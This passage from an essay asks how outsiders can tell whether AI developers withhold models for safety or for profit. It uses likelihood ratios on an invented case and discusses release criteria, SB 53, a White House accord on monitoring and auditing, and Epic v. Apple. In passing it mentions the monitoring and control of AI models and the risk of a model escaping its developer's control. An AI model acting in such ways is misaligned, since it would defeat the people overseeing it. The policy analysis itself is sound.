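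Replicating a withheld model may also give the public less than forking a program does. The Valkey fork gave Redis users an open program again, whereas GPT-5.5 gave people without access to Mythos Preview another closed model. Open replicas, such as those of AlphaFold 3, do restore access, but somebody has to pay to train them and then choose to release them. The public keeps some access when a developer that once released open models stops doing so. People can go on adapting Meta's old Llama models, but few can afford to train a successor as good as Muse Wonder.

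A mistaken release is also harder to undo with model weights than with code. A company can't recall copies of either, but it can make published code less useful by changing its live program. Published weights keep their abilities indefinitely. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can work with hosting sites to stop further downloads, but users can still pass copies to one another.

An honest developer should be more cautious about a release it can't withdraw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a one-in-ten chance of causing 100 units of harm. Three months of testing would catch 80% of such cases, but the delay would lose 5 units of benefit. Testing would prevent 8 units of expected harm, so the delay is worthwhile. If the developer could withdraw the model after only a tenth of the harm, testing would prevent just 0.8 units, and the developer should release immediately.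 A delay that would look like an excuse from a software company can therefore be sensible for open weights. But a developer can use the same argument to keep any model closed forever, so it becomes more important to have a clear condition for ending the delay.

Closed code and closed models also protect different people. Pumfleet said that Cal.com had to put its customers' data first, but Cal.com would lose business if attackers stole that data, so its security motive was partly commercial. Anthropic was trying to protect organisations that might never buy anything from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have too little incentive to prevent harms to third parties, especially when the harm is delayed or hard to trace. Giving up income to protect strangers is therefore better evidence of a safety motive than giving up the same amount to protect customers.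 But a developer may face no consequences if it fails to protect strangers, so it also has less reason to check that its restriction works.

### Popular signs that prove little

Public anger shows that people lost something they valued. InfoQ quotes the programmer Drew DeVault telling Elastic to "play by the goddamn rules", but the same people would probably have been angry if Elastic had closed its code for safety. The developer's response can be more informative. Google DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3's weights after scientists protested, without citing new safety evidence.

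Profiting from withholding a model or code is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because openness can be profitable too. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how publishing AI components brought customers to Google's servers. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's safety reasons help its business because its staff sincerely believe them. Sincerity isn't entirely reassuring, though, since people convinced of their good intentions may not notice when a policy mainly benefits them. A more useful test would be what the company does when safety and profit conflict.

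A poor argument doesn't prove a hidden motive. It's FOSS, a website about open-source software, criticised Cal.com for treating AI only as an attacker's tool, when a leading Linux maintainer appears to be using it to find and fix flaws. The criticism is fair, but NHS England reasoned similarly, though it has no business to protect.

### How the tests compare with published criteria

Several organisations have published criteria for deciding what to release. These mostly address whether withholding is justified, so they overlap with the tests about the harm, the remedy, the breadth of the restriction and the exit condition. The UK government's guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, covers all four. It also has a rule against closing code to make up for poor maintenance, which the eight tests lack. A similar rule would be useful for AI, where a developer might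 keep a model closed instead of paying for better safeguards.

The criteria differ on who bears the burden of proof. The British guidance keeps code open unless a department can describe a specific and credible route to harm. Özcan and colleagues would open advanced models only when credible evidence shows that developers can effectively mitigate the risks. Inconclusive evidence therefore favours publication under the British guidance but withholding under their criterion. The difference is partly because the guidance covers government code, which is usually less dangerous to release than an advanced model's weights.

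Tse and colleagues take a middle position by sorting models into three zones. Developers publish the weights of green-zone models, restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone ones, and suspend the release of red-zone ones. They judge each model by what a well-resourced attacker could retrain it to do and how well society could withstand the harm, so a model could become acceptable to release once defences improve. None of the eight tests directly covers society's resilience, though a good exit condition would take it into account. Z.AI publishes its own models, which gives it an interest in rules that allow open release.

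Researchers also disagree about how other developers' releases should affect a decision to withhold. Kapoor and colleagues hold that the marginal risk of releasing a model is lower when people can already download an equally capable one. Özcan and colleagues treat the same situation as a failure of common standards, because one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. Tse and colleagues compare models with what is already available, but they also want developers to review whether many small increases have added up to a large one. A developer can therefore pass the second test under one set of criteria and fail it under another.

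None of these criteria is designed to establish the developer's motive. Özcan and colleagues say that precedent shouldn't determine whether a model is open, whereas under the fifth test a decision should fit the developer's earlier conduct. Both positions make sense, because a developer's history can reveal why it withheld a model without showing that it was right to do so. The tests of sacrifice, consistency and candour have less support from published release criteria than the others, because they rely mainly on the cases and on research into costly signals.

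Better criteria would still make motives easier to judge. One open problem Ziosi and colleagues list is how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. If Meta had assessed Llama 4 and Muse Wonder against the same published threshold, outsiders could see whether the danger had changed or only Meta's business.

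## A withholding decision judged step by step

A reader can use likelihood ratios to combine the results of the eight tests into one judgement. The case below is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

### An invented announcement

In January, a company announces that its new model is unusually good at breaking into the computers that control power stations and waterworks. It won't sell the model to the public yet. Plant operators can use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but the terms exclude every firm that sells security software, which the company also sells. The company promises to open the model to everyone once an outside laboratory finds that the model's safeguards block 99% of a fixed set of attack requests.

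In March a government institute tests the model and confirms that it can carry out the attacks. In September the laboratory reports that the safeguards have passed, and the company opens the model that month.

The hypothesis to judge is that, without the danger, the developer would have released the model in January. This is false if only business reasons were decisive. It is also false if the safety and business reasons were each enough to make the developer withhold the model, so someone can reject the hypothesis without accusing the company of inventing its fear.

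### From even odds to 75%

A reader who thinks the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false starts at odds of 1 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The last column shows the same calculation for a more sceptical reader, who starts at 1 to 3.

| Evidence | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Odds, starting from 1 to 1 | Odds, starting from 1 to 3 |
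|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute confirms the danger | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| The restriction also blocks competitors | 0.3 | 0.6 | ½ | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| The company keeps its exit condition | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If a danger was serious enough to change a company's plans, testers will usually find it, so the first probability is high. The second, 0.4, is well above zero because a company can have both a commercial motive and a dangerous model. Terms that block competitors count against the safety hypothesis, but only by a factor of two, since a company that fears the danger may also write its terms too broadly.

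The exit condition changes the odds most. A company that wanted to keep the model closed anyway would have a reason to delay the laboratory's test or dispute its result. Some of these companies would still open the model, perhaps because the market had changed, and some sincere companies would not, because their safeguards never passed the test.

The reader ends at odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. In the spring, when the institute's results and the terms of access were known but nothing had been released, the same reader would have been back at even odds. The release was the best evidence in this case, and it came eight months after the announcement.

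The remaining tests barely change the result. With either motive, the company would have said the model was dangerous. It has no similar earlier product to compare with this one, and nobody outside the company knows how much income it gave up. It never admitted that excluding security firms helps its own sales, but sincere and insincere companies alike often stay silent on that point.

### Why the 75% is only rough

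The sceptical reader gave the same evidence the same weight but finished at 50% because of a different starting estimate. Neither reader made a mistake. Two people who disagree about a real case may also agree on every fact in it, and they would save time by stating their starting estimates.

A sensible starting point is how often similar companies turned out to have withheld things for safety reasons. But a reader who starts at odds of 1 to 3 because this company has misused safety arguments before can't count that history against it again as a failed test of consistency.

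Counting related evidence separately causes the same trouble. Suppose the company had also published a detailed description of the attack, and the reader gave that its own ratio of 2. The odds would rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. But the institute tested that same attack. Once the institute has confirmed it, a good description is hardly more likely under one motive than the other, so its ratio should be close to 1. Repetition adds no evidence either. For example, the many commentators who quoted AISLE's work on Mythos Preview all relied on one set of experiments.

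The ratios are the weakest part. Setting the 0.2 properly would require a collection of companies that would have withheld their models even without a danger, and a count of how many kept an exit condition. No such collection exists. Only a few of the 16 decisions compared in the previous section have a well-established motive, mostly because somebody senior stated it.

Suppose a researcher did find ten such companies, two of which had kept their condition. If three had kept it, the 0.2 would become 0.3 and the final answer would fall to 67%. If only one had, the final answer would rise to 86%. Because a single company can change the result this much, the evidence would justify saying "probably" but not giving a figure.

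### When either reason would have been enough

The single percentage also doesn't distinguish between two ways the hypothesis can be false: business was decisive, or the decision was overdetermined. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the company. Suppose a third of the false cases are overdetermined, and the institute confirms the danger in 80% of those and in 20% of the cases that business decided. The weighted average is the 0.4 used above. If the other probabilities stay the same, the evidence changes the two readers' views as follows.

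| | Even start: before | Even start: after | Sceptical start: before | Sceptical start: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company would have released without the danger | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Overdetermined | 17% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Business was decisive | 33% | 8% | 50% | 17% |

The readers still disagree about whether the company would have released a harmless model. But they largely agree, at 92% and 83%, that the danger was a real reason for withholding this one, because it was also a real reason in the overdetermined cases.

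If the evidence suggests that the safety reason and the business reason would each have been enough on its own, the safety reason was probably honest but incomplete. That would contradict both a company's claim that it acted "purely" for safety and a critic's claim that the danger was a pretext. The restriction may also outlast the danger because the business reason would remain, so good safeguards alone may not be enough to get customers access.

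It also helps to divide the decision into parts. Safety and commercial reasons may each have been enough to keep the public out for eight months, while the ban on security firms may have been purely commercial. The company could have vetted those firms as it vetted plant operators, and they would have helped defenders.

### What evaluators and auditors can add

 

Outside evaluators provide strong evidence about the danger but much weaker evidence about the motive, so the institute's test only doubles the odds in the example. Dated results are better evidence of motive. If the laboratory had passed the safeguards in May and the company had still waited until September, the delay would need another explanation. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, makes some of this easier to follow. It requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose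 whether third-party evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Auditors may soon provide more information. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

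The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

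For now the accord provides almost no evidence about companies' motives. An auditor who checks whether controls work has no particular reason to ask why a company withheld a model. The reports go to the company's own directors, and the company hires the auditor, an arrangement that weakened the early audits Ziosi and colleagues describe. An auditor could still help by publishing the date a model's safeguards became good enough for release.

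### California's ban on false statements about risk

SB 53 also forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A company that invented a catastrophic danger to justify closing a model would be making a false statement about risk, even though people usually think of such a rule as a way to stop companies from hiding dangers.

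The ban is narrow. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a hacker who closely directs a model may therefore fall outside the definition, and the ban may not cover a company's exaggerations about how much its model helps such hackers.

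The law has its own version of marginal risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law excludes information that is already public in a similar form, unless the source is another foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore discount information people can find in a library, but not information they can get from a competitor's model. This keeps the baseline from shifting as competitors release new models.

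Penalties are modest. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, large developers (annual revenue of at least $500 million) face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general enforces. In April 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in under 20 minutes. A company would probably worry more about an investigation that uncovered internal documents.

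A participant in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban encourages silence, because companies may avoid talking about catastrophic risk if any statement could later count as misleading. That would be a loss, since outsiders can check only specific claims. The required reports limit how quiet a large developer can be, though they don't oblige it to explain why it withheld a model.

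An earlier version of California's bill went further and required independent audits from 2030, by which time the California State Assembly expected the auditing industry to have grown enough. Later amendments removed the requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The same analysis describes protection for employees who report a developer's false statements about how it manages the gravest risks. These employees could be a better source on motive than an auditor, because they may have been present when the company decided.

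A statement covered by SB 53 deserves somewhat more trust than an ordinary press release in its claims about the danger, but not in what it implies about the motive.

### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their main business risks in filings, and investors can sue over materially misleading statements. These filings are useful partly because they are written for investors. A company that tells the public it closed a model for safety may tell investors that closed models protect its market position.

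However, lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a general warning about misuse or competition would probably appear whatever the company's motive. Praise for openness is no better as evidence, since HashiCorp's prospectus praised open source less than two years before the company changed its licence.

Figures are harder to slant than words. In the invented case, sales figures for the company's security software would show how much it stood to gain by shutting out rivals. A prospectus such as Anthropic's would help most if it showed how much computing power the company had when it restricted Mythos Preview.

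### Documents that a court can demand

Internal records from the time of the decision are the strongest evidence of motive, and companies seldom publish them unprompted. OpenAI released old emails during its dispute with Musk, but it chose which ones. A court can order a company to hand over records it hasn't released, as happened to Apple in its dispute with Epic Games.

Epic sued Apple over its App Store rules. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Apple had a genuine security reason for distributing iPhone apps only through its own store, where it could check them for malicious software. She also ordered Apple to let developers link to other payment methods.

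*Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), the appeals court's opinion, recounts how Apple responded. Apple had considered either charging no commission on linked purchases but restricting the links, or charging 27% with few restrictions. It combined the 27% commission with the restrictions. On a $10 purchase inside an app, a developer paid Apple $3. On a linked purchase of the same amount, the developer would pay Apple $2.70 plus a card-processing fee, which Apple knew would be more than 30 cents. The court found no evidence that any developer had accepted these terms.

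Gonzalez Rogers came to suspect that Apple had devised its justification afterwards for use in court, and ordered it to produce all its documents about the decision. Apple claimed that many were confidential legal advice, but withdrew or lost most of those claims. The documents showed Apple calculating how much inconvenience would make linking unprofitable for developers. Apple had also said that it based its commission on a consultant's report, but the report was dated January 2024, and the record suggested that Apple had chosen the rate in July 2023.

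In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, found that it had tried to mislead the court with "pretextual" justifications, and called its reliance on the report "a sham". Sworn testimony had not revealed this. *Apple Dealt Stinging Court Defeat on App Store Sales Commissions* (Sisco, 2025) quotes her finding that Apple had adopted a witness's "lies and misrepresentations" by not correcting them.

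The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but rejected a total ban on commissions. Perkins Coie's *Epic v. Apple* explains that Apple may recover costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling the links. When Apple sought a further appeal, the same court found no substantial question for the Supreme Court to review, according to an order in Apple's court papers (Apple, 2026).

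The Supreme Court took the case anyway in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*), but limited its review to one legal question (iClarified, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*). Apple argues that a court shouldn't punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*) and that contempt requires clear notice of the specific conduct an order prohibits (Apple, 2026). In late November the appeal was still pending, and 32 states and the District of Columbia supported Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

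Apple could win on that question without showing that its explanations were honest. Even if a court overturned the contempt finding, the consultant's report would still be dated six months after the decision it supposedly supported.

The 2025 findings concerned different restrictions, so they don't show that Apple's security reason of 2021 was false. That reason was genuine, but it didn't make Apple's later explanations true, because a company's honesty about one restriction is limited evidence of its honesty about the next.

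Dates would be just as revealing for an AI developer. Suppose a court obtained the invented company's records, and one document showed that the company had decided to keep the public out before it ran any hacking tests. If such a document would exist in 5% of cases where the hypothesis is true and 50% of cases where it is false, the likelihood ratio is one-tenth. The reader who had reached 75% would drop to 23%, so that document would outweigh everything the reader had learned from outside the company.

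Few AI cases will produce such a document. Epic needed years of litigation and a judge who was already suspicious. Apple's reasons mattered legally because it was under a court order, but withholding a model is usually lawful whatever the motive, so a court will seldom have grounds to ask for the records.
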